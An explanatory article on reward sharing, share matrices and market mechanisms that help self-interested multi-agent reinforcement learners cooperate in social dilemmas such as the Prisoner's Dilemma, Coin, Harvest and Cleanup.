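# Reward markets, reward sharing and acknowledgment tokens among learning agents

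## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate, and what exchanging reward could change

Reward markets, reward sharing and acknowledgment tokens are methods for getting artificial learning agents to cooperate even though each agent pursues only its own goal. They let agents pass reward to one another, so that the good or harm an agent does to the others affects the reward it learns from. The methods come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies several learners in a shared environment, and most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2024. These experiments use small simulated games, but the problems that motivate them are larger. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) names autonomous driving, smart electricity grids and networks of connected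 devices as places where systems with separate goals have to coexist.

### Learning agents and Markov games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment and picks an action, then receives a number called the reward as the environment moves to a new state. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy. It adjusts this policy to increase the expected sum of its future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight.

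The standard model for several such agents is the Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for the probability of the next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and one reward function per agent. If all the reward functions are identical, the agents form a team. If they always sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes, and in them agents can gain by working together but also at each other's expense. An agent's environment reward is the reward it gets from the task itself. Its shaped reward is the environment reward after trades, sharing or tokens have changed it, and the agent learns from the shaped reward instead.

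Independent learning is the simplest way to train agents in a Markov game. Each agent trains its own policy on its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about how the others learn. Independent learning needs no coordinator or exchange of information, but whenever one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for all the others.

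Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call agents of this type naive learners and write down their learning rule. If θ₁ stands for the parameters of agent 1's policy, V₁ for its expected return and δ for a small step size, then after each round of experience

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ₁. The other agent's policy θ₂ affects the value of V₁. The other agent's return, V₂, appears nowhere in the rule.

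### The Prisoner's Dilemma

What that omission costs is easiest to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Foerster and colleagues use these rewards, with agent 1's reward first in each pair:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it dominates cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

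When agent 1 switches from cooperating to defecting, it gains 1 and agent 2 loses 2, falling from −1 to −3 if agent 2 cooperates or from 0 to −2 if agent 2 defects. The pair's total drops from −2 to −3 when one agent defects, and to −4 when both do. But the defector's own reward doesn't include the other agent's loss, so an agent that learns only from its own reward gets no feedback that would teach it to avoid causing that loss.

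In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off when all do so. Leibo and colleagues define this precisely for two players using four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of two further conditions holds: T > R (greed, where exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one) or P > S (fear, where cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting too). The Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3 meets every condition, so it contains both greed and fear.

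But when the same two agents play indefinitely, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, for instance through tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. An agent could therefore in principle learn to cooperate out of pure self-interest, but independent learners mostly don't. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners 50 times, with each agent able to observe the previous round. The average reward was −1.98 per step, almost exactly that of permanent mutual defection. Their own method, LOLA, has an agent take into account how its behaviour will change the other agent's next learning step. Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat in the same game, and their average reward was −1.06 with exact gradients.

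One option is to change the learning rule and leave the rewards alone. Phan and colleagues object that such methods require knowledge of the other agents' objectives and histories, and that their second-order derivatives take a lot of computation for large neural networks. (Foerster and colleagues showed that an agent can estimate the other's policy from observed behaviour, though with weaker results.) A more obvious remedy is to train every agent on the sum of everyone's rewards, so that each agent's reward includes the benefit its actions bring to others. But with one common signal, an agent can hardly tell whose action earned the reward. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds that training on a global reward does not scale easily to large populations, and that self-interested parties may decline to adopt it. This last objection seems the most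 serious for systems with different owners. Exchanging reward is attractive because each agent keeps its own objective and only the reward it receives changes.

### Coin, Harvest and Cleanup

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single choice, but elsewhere it is usually a course of behaviour that an agent has to learn. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas to capture this. These are Markov games in which whole policies, compared by their long-run returns, satisfy the inequalities above. For more than two players, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a Schelling diagram, which plots what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting, given how many of the others cooperate. Such diagrams remain the usual way to check that a game is a social dilemma. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues,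 2025) applies them to a newer collection of sequential social dilemmas, written to need less computation.

Three games recur in the experiments on exchanging reward.

**Coin** is the game most similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A red and a blue agent move around a small grid (3 by 3 cells in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022)) that holds one red or blue coin at a time. An agent earns 1 for picking up a coin of any colour, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two equally fast agents that take every coin earn nothing on average, because each gains 1 for every coin it takes and loses 2 for half of the coins the other takes. If both leave the other's coins alone, both earn a positive return. *LOQA* (2024) notes a difficulty that the matrix game lacks, which is that an agent has to learn to collect coins before it can learn which ones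 to leave. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners learn to collect coins but take both colours indiscriminately.

Phan and colleagues extended the game to four agents, which makes greedy play more harmful to the group. A coin picked up by a random agent has the wrong colour three times out of four, so each pickup changes the group's total reward by 1 − 2 × ¾ = −0.5 on average. In their experiments, naive learners did significantly worse than agents that moved at random, because getting better at collecting coins lowered the group's total reward.

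**Harvest** is a commons, a shared resource that overuse can destroy. Agents receive a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and they can hit each other with a beam that removes the target from play for 25 steps. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, but a bare patch stays bare until the episode ends. The agent that takes the last apple of a patch gets the full reward for it but bears only part of the loss, because everyone who would have harvested there loses the future apples.

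Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced this game and followed independent learners through training. A single agent, alone on a map, learned to harvest sustainably, but groups at first did not. For roughly 900 episodes, the agents in groups harvested clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became efficient and stripped the map, until they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. The yield later recovered because the agents learned to shoot each other out of the game, which left fewer of them to harvest. Since a lone agent could plan ahead well enough to harvest sustainably, the groups' failure came from dividing the rewards among agents.

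In **Cleanup**, the agents have to produce the resource first. Apples grow in a field only while a separate body of water is clean enough, and waste constantly builds up in the water. Cleaning earns nothing and keeps the cleaner away from the field, where others can pick the apples its work makes possible. Each episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so if nobody cleans, nobody earns anything. Hughes and colleagues ran both Harvest and Cleanup with five agents. To confirm that the games are social dilemmas, they forced some agents to cooperate or defect, for example by removing the ability to clean, and plotted the results as Schelling diagrams. Their standard self-interested learners failed to find a socially beneficial outcome in either game.

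### Measuring the outcome

The main measure is efficiency, the sum of all agents' environment rewards in an episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it runs from −4 per round for mutual defection to −2 for mutual cooperation. Efficiency excludes shaped reward, which could be high even if agents only sent each other tokens and collected no apples. Perolat and colleagues divide the sum by the length of the episode, so raw figures from different papers are often not comparable.

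Another measure for Coin is the own-coin rate, the share of collected coins that agents of the matching colour picked up. Agents that ignore colour score about 50 per cent with two players and 25 per cent with four. LOLA agents reached around 80 per cent with two players.

Equality measures how evenly the returns fall. If Rᵢ is agent i's total reward in the episode and N the number of agents, then

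E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ).

Equality is 1 when all agents have equal returns and 1/N when one agent has everything, which is 0.5 for two agents. The measure makes sense only when the total return is positive, and Phan and colleagues report it for Harvest but not for Coin. Efficiency doesn't guarantee equality, since a pair in Cleanup in which one agent cleans and the other picks every apple may be highly efficient but score only 0.5 on equality. Studies of Harvest often also report sustainability (the average time at which rewards arrive, which is later if the apples last) and peace (the average number of agents in play rather than sitting out after a hit).

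### What agents could exchange

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging reward can benefit both agents. When agent 2 switches from defecting to cooperating, it loses 1 and agent 1 gains 2. If agent 1 gives agent 2 between 1 and 2 for cooperating, both are better off. If both agents make the same offer, cooperating becomes the dominant choice for each, the two transfers cancel, and each agent ends up with −1.

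Learning agents can make something like this deal in several ways. They can trade shares, which are claims on a fixed fraction of another agent's reward, so that an agent with a large enough share in another loses by harming it. They can pay for actions, with one agent naming an action and paying the other if it performs it. Or they can send acknowledgment tokens, which are numbers that the receiver adds to its own reward, roughly like thanks.

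Two other methods, gifting and LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), are the usual baselines. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) was the first study of gifting, which gives each agent an extra action that rewards another agent. In LIO, by Yang and colleagues, each agent learns an incentive function that sets the rewards it gives to others. It learns this function by anticipating how those rewards will change what the others learn.

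The difference matters because an agent that gives a reward loses some of its own immediately but benefits only after the recipient has changed its policy, typically many episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode, so an agent trained this way has trouble learning that giving rewards benefits it. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, agents with a plain give-reward action solved a simple lever-and-door game on some runs and failed on others. LIO waits until the recipients have updated their policies and everyone has played again, then adjusts the incentive function according to the giver's own environment reward. In Cleanup this produced the division of labour described above, with one agent cleaning and the other harvesting and rewarding the cleaner, and their total reward came close to that of agents trained centrally on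 the joint reward.

A LIO agent can also exploit its partner. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The total environment reward settled near −3, below the −2 that mutual cooperation would have given.

Results like this depend on the terms of the exchange, and four questions help to sort the schemes. One is whether the total reward is preserved. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) tests two variants of gifting as a baseline. In the zero-sum variant, the giver loses exactly what it gives. In the budget variant, each agent gives from a fixed allowance per episode, so gifts add new reward to the system without reducing the giver's own. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive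 Games* (2024) keeps the total constant by having each agent split its reward into fractions that sum to one and give some of them to other agents. Phan and colleagues concede that their tokens do not preserve the total, and that the extra reward changes the game itself. A scheme that creates reward may bring about cooperation simply because the extra reward comes from outside the group.

It also matters whether payment depends on behaviour. An agent that holds a share of another's reward receives that share whatever it does, but an agent offered payment for an action is paid only if it takes that action.

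LIO assumes that a recipient cannot refuse an incentive, which Yang and colleagues list among its open problems. A trade requires both agents to agree, which protects them but gives them more to learn. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) point out that economic models assume that agents already know how to trade. A reinforcement learner starts without knowing what its offers do, or even that the other agents have goals.

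The market schemes rely on a central function to match offers and transfer rewards, while tokens pass directly between neighbours. In the simulations, the experimenter's code enforces both kinds of exchange by adding what an agent receives to the reward it learns from. An agent under someone else's control could leave what it receives out of that reward.

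## How a share in another agent's reward changes a game

Shares are the easiest form of exchange to analyse because they apply regardless of what the agents do. Once the agents have agreed on the fractions, the exchange turns the original table of rewards into a new one, to which ordinary game theory applies.

### The share matrix

Suppose n agents earn environment rewards r₁, …, rₙ, and let wᵢⱼ be the fraction of agent j's environment reward that goes to agent i. Agent i's shaped reward is then

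r′ᵢ = wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂ + … + wᵢₙrₙ,

or, for all the agents at once, r′ = W r, where W is the n-by-n matrix of shares. The entries on its diagonal are the own shares. Without any exchange, W has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and r′ = r.

Column j of W lists the share of agent j's reward that each agent receives. If every column sums to one, each agent's reward is distributed in full and only once, so the shaped rewards add up to the same total as the environment rewards. A column that sums to less than one destroys reward, and a column that sums to more than one creates it. A row can have any sum, since an agent may hold claims on many others and end up with more than it earned. Losses are shared in the same way as gains.

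### The Prisoner's Dilemma with shares

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let each agent keep an own share s and give the remaining 1 − s to the other agent. Agent 1's shaped reward is s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂, which gives:

| Agent 1's shaped reward | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1 | −3s |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −3(1 − s) | −2 |

Suppose each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 does better by cooperating when −1 > −3(1 − s). If agent 2 defects, agent 1 does better by cooperating when −3s > −2. Both inequalities reduce to s < 2/3. The game is symmetric, so cooperation is dominant for both agents when each keeps less than two-thirds of its own reward.

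Defecting raises an agent's own reward by 1 and reduces the other agent's by 2. If each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and receives 1 − s of the other's, a defector gains s and loses 2(1 − s), and these are equal at the threshold s = 2/3. If the agents transfer less than a third of their rewards, the equilibrium doesn't change. With s = 0.8, for example, a lone defector gets −0.6, which is better than the −1 of mutual cooperation, and both agents still end up at −2.

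At s = 1/2 the full table is:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Each agent now gets half of the pair's total reward, so their interests are identical, and cooperating is worth 0.5 more to each agent whatever the other does. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) tested this with independent learners. The pair's total settled at −4 per round without shares, and at −2 when the experimenters imposed an equal division of all rewards. This result doesn't show whether agents would reach an equal division by trading.

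### Public goods with many agents

In a linear public goods game, each of n agents has one unit and can keep or contribute it. Every contributed unit grows by a factor of k, with 1 < k < n, and all n agents split the result equally. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back k/n, which is less than 1, so a self-interested agent keeps its unit. The group gains k − 1 from each contribution.

Now let each agent keep an own share s and spread the rest evenly, so that every other agent gets (1 − s)/(n − 1) of its reward. One contribution changes the contributor's environment reward by k/n − 1 and raises everyone else's by k/n. The contributor's shaped reward therefore changes by

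s(k/n − 1) + (n − 1) · (1 − s)/(n − 1) · k/n = k/n − s.

An agent gains by contributing when s < k/n. Its shares in the whole group's rewards add up to one agent's reward, so it receives a benefit of k/n for any s. Sharing only reduces the part of the cost it bears, from 1 to s.

For k = 2, the thresholds compare with equal division as follows:

| Agents n | Contributing pays when s is below k/n | Equal division, s = 1/n | Fraction given away at the threshold |
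|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 87.5% |

Agents can always keep k times the share they would keep under equal division. In large groups this still means giving nearly everything away because, with k fixed, each agent gets less from any one contribution as the group grows. If k grew in proportion to n, as it might for clean water that everyone can enjoy in full, the threshold would stay the same.

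### The smallest transfer that removes a dilemma

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) turn this kind of threshold into a general measure. Their definition of a social dilemma is stricter than the inequalities of Leibo and colleagues. An agent that switches to cooperating must raise the total reward, whatever the others do. Each agent must earn more by defecting in at least one situation, and all agents must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A dilemma counts as resolved when the outcome with the highest total reward is dominant, so that no agent needs to trust or predict the others.

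The *symmetrical self-interest level*, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep with the dilemma still resolved, when all agents keep the same share and divide the rest evenly among the others. It is at least 1/n, because at 1/n every agent's shaped reward is the group average, and an agent that maximises the average cooperates by definition. For a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating gives the other agent c and defecting gains the defector d, s* = c/(c + d). Willis and colleagues use c = 3 and d = 1, which gives 3/4. With c = 2 and d = 1, subtracting 3 from every reward gives the game worked out above, and the formula gives the same 2/3.

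Spreading the rest evenly can be wasteful. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with two three-player versions of their game. In both, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator creates a benefit of 3. In the symmetrical version the other two players split the benefit, and in the cyclical version it all goes to the next player in a ring. Under even spreading, s* is 3/5 for both. But in the ring each agent needs a stake only in the one agent it can help:

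| | From agent 1 | From agent 2 | From agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To agent 1** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **To agent 2** | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| **To agent 3** | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Agent 1's cooperation benefits agent 2, so agent 1 holds a quarter of agent 2's reward. Every agent keeps 3/4 of its own reward, as in the two-player game. This share is the *general self-interest level*, g*, the largest value that the smallest own share can take among all reward-preserving matrices that make cooperation dominant.

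The gap between the two measures widens quickly. With ten players, spreading reward evenly requires each agent to keep 1/4 or less in both versions, but when the spread can be uneven, each agent in the ring can keep 3/4. Willis and colleagues also consider a circle in which everyone affects everyone else, but the effect halves with each step of distance. In that game, g* falls as the circle grows but levels off near 3/7. Each agent only has to share with its two nearest neighbours, because more distant agents get their incentive from their own neighbours. This favours schemes that exchange reward locally. In the symmetrical version, uneven sharing doesn't let agents keep more, and both measures fall towards zero.

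For a game without a convenient structure, a linear program finds the matrix. It maximises the smallest own share, subject to each agent's fractions summing to one and to cooperation giving every agent at least as much reward as defection, whatever the others choose. With n players, the second requirement produces n·2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues' solver took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17, with the time roughly tripling for each extra player. In one irregular three-player game, the solver's matrix had a smallest own share of 0.487, compared with 0.364 under even spreading.

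*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) introduced an earlier, related measure. A game's selfishness level is the smallest fraction α of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best outcome a Nash equilibrium. For the public goods game with multiplier k, α = (1 − k/n)/(k − 1). An agent with this payoff weighs its own reward by 1 + α and everyone else's by α. Rescaled so that the weights sum to one, its own weight is (1 + α)/(1 + nα), which equals k/n, the threshold derived above. However, Apt and Schäfer add payoff without stating its source, whereas shares only move existing reward. They also require the best outcome to be an equilibrium, whereas Willis and colleagues require dominance. Apt and Schäfer find that some games have an infinite selfishness level, including the tragedy of the commons and Cournot competition, where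 firms choose how much to produce. In those games, the exact optimum becomes an equilibrium only if every agent holds an equal share of everyone's reward.

### Estimating the threshold in Markov games

A linear program needs a table of rewards, and games like Harvest and Cleanup have too many possible policies to list in one. Agents in these games can also cooperate partially. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a public goods game with n agents, where s is the share of its own reward each agent keeps. Contributions up to a certain level are multiplied by k₁, and contributions above it by a smaller k₂. Agents contribute up to that level when s is between k₂/n and k₁/n, and contribute everything only when s is below k₂/n.

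The definition extends to Markov games by replacing actions with whole policies and single rewards with returns over an episode. The value of s* is then estimated by training, as the largest s at which independent learners earn about as much total reward as they do when s is low, down to 1/n.

The researchers deliberately start with selfish policies by first training agents without any sharing, adding one player at a time. They then lower s in steps and continue training to see when the selfish policies give way to cooperative ones. If agents abandon even entrenched selfish behaviour, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that s. Each setting ran with five random seeds and 9,000 episodes per step, and the estimate is the largest s whose mean total is not significantly below the best one.

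They applied this to seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup from Melting Pot, a public collection of multi-agent test games. In Harvest, groups of up to four managed the apples well without any sharing, but groups of five to seven stripped the map. Lowering s then gave these mean total rewards:

| Own share s | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | not listed |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
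| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | not listed | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues put s* between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. Equal division among seven agents would give each a share of 0.14. At s = 0.29, each agent keeps 0.29 of its own reward and gets about 0.12 of every other agent's, so an apple it picks is worth 2.5 times as much to it as one another agent picks. In Cleanup, it is worth twice as much. One agent that had cleaned only when apples ran out began cleaning full time. It picked no apples and got its reward from its shares in the others' harvest.

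The Harvest result is fairly clear, because the total nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29. The Cleanup estimate is less certain. The researchers counted a total as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for s = 0.29 was 0.06, so the more usual cut-off of 0.05 would have raised the estimate by one step. When agents started from policies trained without other players, they also learned to cooperate at an s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly.

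In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing made results slightly worse. Players could eat red mushrooms, which rewarded only the eater, or green ones, which rewarded everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so the green ones are the better choice even for a selfish agent, although the game looks like a dilemma. Learners trained without the gradual build-up of players failed to discover this because the benefit arrives many steps later. A group can therefore do badly even when its members' interests don't conflict, and in that case reward sharing doesn't address the cause.

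### What shares leave unsolved

Even with the right incentives, agents may face several good outcomes and have no way to choose between them. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. With equal own shares of 3/5, all three such outcomes become equilibria, but the players don't know which of them should defect. An unequal matrix can make one of these outcomes dominant, but only if the players choose it in advance and accept own shares as low as 3/11. The seven Harvest agents had a milder version of this problem. Even with an effective team reward, they collected less in total than a single agent did alone on the map, so all seven would have gained if six had stood idle in a corner.

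More concern for others can widen the range of bad equilibria. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) bounds how far equilibria can fall short of the best outcome when players give some weight to others' costs. The worst-case bound gets worse as altruism rises in cost-sharing games and in congestion games, where players choose routes that slow down with use. An altruistic driver may stay in a bad arrangement that a selfish driver would leave to save time, because moving alone would delay others. However, for a simple class of congestion games, the bound on ordinary Nash equilibria improves with altruism. These worst-case bounds don't predict what learners will do, but they explain why Willis and colleagues insist on dominance.

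*Fairness over Equality* (2026) notes that in asymmetric games some agents face a stronger dilemma than others, and that studies of social dilemmas rarely address this. Willis and colleagues' clearest example is a "tycoon" who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone, while the others play only with the tycoon. With ten players, the tycoon can keep no more than a quarter of its reward, because it has to give each of the nine others a twelfth. Each of the others needs to give the tycoon only a twelfth of its reward, but would defect again if it kept more than a quarter. The remaining two-thirds can go to anyone else.

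The threshold doesn't determine how to divide this surplus fairly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player earns three times as much as the other, mutual cooperation earns them 9 and 3, but one valid matrix leaves both with 6. Willis and colleagues suggest a neutral account, which they call the lawyer, that returns the surplus to the agents that cooperated. Under one rule, the players would end up with 8 and 4. Training agents on their total reward can also produce an unequal split. In a two-player version of Cleanup, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) found that QMIX, which trains agents centrally in this way, scored high but left one agent with far more than the other. When agents actually transfer shares of their reward, an agent that cleans receives some of it.

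All of this assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing to every agent. Multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best for it, so an independent learner would behave as before, but it does change the total. If agent 1's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma were three times as large, mutual cooperation would total −4, but the total would be −3 if agent 1 defected while agent 2 cooperated. With s = 1/2, agent 1 would then defect and agent 2 would go on cooperating, because the change of units made exploitation the outcome with the highest total. In the simulated games everyone counts the same apples, so the problem doesn't come up, but systems built by different companies have no such common measure. Willis and colleagues therefore list a currency that all players value equally as a requirement of their method, along with the ability to make binding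 agreements.

### The cost of sharing everything

Equal division resolves every dilemma under Willis and colleagues' definition. But like training on a common total, it creates a credit assignment problem, because agents must work out whose action earned the reward. With n agents, each agent's own environment reward has a weight of only 1/n in the reward it learns from.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the agents' environment rewards vary independently and by the same amount. The fraction of the variance in an agent's shaped reward that comes from its own environment reward is then

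s² / (s² + (1 − s)²/(n − 1)).

Suppose the agents' rewards are independent and equally variable. With four agents, an agent's own reward then accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in what it receives under equal division, and 75 per cent at the public goods threshold for k = 2. With sixteen agents, the figures are about 6 per cent and 23 per cent. Rewards in a real public goods game are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but letting each agent keep a somewhat larger share of its own reward evidently preserves much more of the signal from that reward.

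In policy-gradient methods, which estimate from experience how to adjust a policy, the problem adds noise to the estimates. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that poor credit assignment makes estimates of how good each action was more variable, which slows learning. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that the variance of the update grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), drones that learned from individual rewards had higher success rates than drones with a shared reward at all five task densities. The paper attributes the gap on larger grids to the shared signal becoming unclear as agents are added. Those drones had a common mission,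 so individual rewards carried little risk of conflict, but using individual rewards in a social dilemma would bring the dilemma back.

Some sharing can make learning easier, though. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, analyse a world with two places. Visiting the first switches on a reward that any agent can collect at the second. An agent on its own gets 0 for visiting the switch, but in a team of n that divides each reward r equally, it gets at least r/n if a teammate is collecting at that moment. This becomes more likely as the team grows. The agent therefore gets immediate feedback that visiting the switch, an unrewarded job like cleaning in Cleanup, is useful. Beyond some team size, sharing makes learning harder, because an agent receives similar rewards whatever it does and so has too little information to learn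 from.

In both Harvest and Cleanup, Willis and colleagues also found that intermediate sharing did better than a full team reward. New agents trained at the estimated s* reached a higher total than agents trained at 1/n. Earlier, in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) gave each agent a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. If the weights ψ, φ and ω sum to one, an agent in a team of m and a population of n has an own share of ψ + φ/m + ω/n. In their experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup, a population could earn over 30 per cent more when its agents kept some personal or team interest than when all of them pursued the population's average. The fully aligned agents had no conflict of interest, so their lower earnings must have come from difficulties in learning and coordination.

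## Stochastic market games: trading shares and paying for actions

In the calculations so far, an experimenter or a solver sets how much of its reward each agent keeps. In a market, the agents decide this themselves by making each other offers while they play, and they learn from the results which offers are worth making.

### Earlier markets inside learning systems

Machine learning first used markets to divide up credit. In John Holland's bucket brigade (1985), probably the earliest algorithm of this kind, many rules compete to control one system. Each rule has a condition and an action, and it bids to act when the system's state meets its condition. The highest bidder acts, and its bid goes to the rules whose earlier actions led to that state, so a rule that only sets up later actions still earns something. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed using trade and prices to coordinate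 distributed computing tasks. Eric Baum's Hayek machine (1999) added property rights to the bucket brigade and let agents invest in their own descendants and profit from them. Michael Chang and colleagues (2020) combined trading the right to act with several reinforcement learning algorithms.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe agents that choose actions through an internal market of sub-agents, and split the state into separate "goods" so that the sub-agents can specialise.

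In systems like these, the participants work on a common task and the market determines who contributed what. *Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) reviews the earlier work, then applies markets instead to agents with separate and partly conflicting goals. The market is meant to give each agent a reason to care about how its actions affect the others.

### What a stochastic market game is

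"Stochastic game" is another name for a Markov game. A stochastic market game adds two things to it. Each agent gets a set of market actions, from which it chooses at every step in addition to its action in the environment. A market function M then takes the state, everyone's market actions and the environment rewards, and returns the shaped rewards:

(r′₁, …, r′ₙ) = M(s, m₁, …, mₙ, r₁, …, rₙ),

where s is the state, mᵢ is agent i's market action and rᵢ its environment reward.

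This definition doesn't require the shaped rewards to add up to the environment rewards, so a market function could also create or destroy reward. The two markets that Schmid and colleagues build preserve the total, because whatever one agent pays, another receives. In a doctoral dissertation on the same markets, *Dezentrale Marktmechanismen zur Förderung kooperativen Verhaltens in selbstinteressierten Multiagentensystemen*, Schmid (2022) adds a price to the definition and points out that it is set externally. The agents can choose whether and how often to trade, but they cannot negotiate the size of a payment.

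In the shareholder market, which Schmid and colleagues call unconditional, agents trade shares. In their action market, which is conditional, agents pay for actions. Other conditional markets could make payment depend on an event or a state of the environment. The shareholder and action markets both assume that the environment enforces every deal, so no agent can cheat.

### One step of the market, and the debts it leaves

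At each step, every agent picks an environment action and a market action. The environment moves to its next state and issues the rewards. Then the market function enters all offers in two n-by-n matrices, one for selling (S) and one for buying (B). Agent i buys from agent j if i's offer to buy from j, Bᵢⱼ, matches j's offer to sell to i, Sⱼᵢ. The market function then adjusts the rewards, and each agent trains on its adjusted reward.

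The published pseudocode computes the trades as S ∧ B, an entry-by-entry "and". This would match agent i's offer to sell to j with i's own offer to buy from j, so one of the matrices must be transposed first to produce the trades described in the text.

In the shareholder market, the entries are 0 or 1, because a share comes with no further terms. In the action market, a buying offer is the environment action that agent i would like agent j to perform, and the selling offer is the environment action that agent j does perform. A trade happens when the two are the same, so an agent has no separate way to agree to a sale or refuse one.

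Payments don't always go through immediately. The market function keeps a balance sheet, another n-by-n matrix, of what each agent owes every other agent. An agent pays only when it is solvent, meaning that it has earned a positive reward. Suppose agent 1 offers agent 2 a price of 1 for some action and agent 2 performs it, but agent 1 earns nothing at that step. The market function records a debt of 1. If agent 1 earns a reward of 5 ten steps later, it pays agent 2 and keeps 4. If agent 1 earns nothing more before the episode ends, agent 2 gets nothing.

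The balance sheet is part of the state, so in principle agents can take debts into account. The experimenter can switch off the solvency rule and let agents pay even when their rewards are zero or negative. This matters for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards of −1, −3, 0 and −2, where no agent ever earns a positive reward, so none would ever pay under the solvency rule.

### The shareholder market

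In the shareholder market, when agent i buys a share of agent j, i receives a fixed fraction d of j's reward from then on. Schmid and colleagues call d the dividend. In the share matrix W, each sale moves d from j's own entry wⱼⱼ to i's entry wᵢⱼ. To limit the number of possible offers, each agent can make only one offer per step, either to buy or to sell, and any agent can accept an offer to sell.

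A share can also have a purchase price, but Schmid and colleagues consider this unnecessary. They expect that an agent with a lot at stake will give its shares away so that others have an interest in its success.

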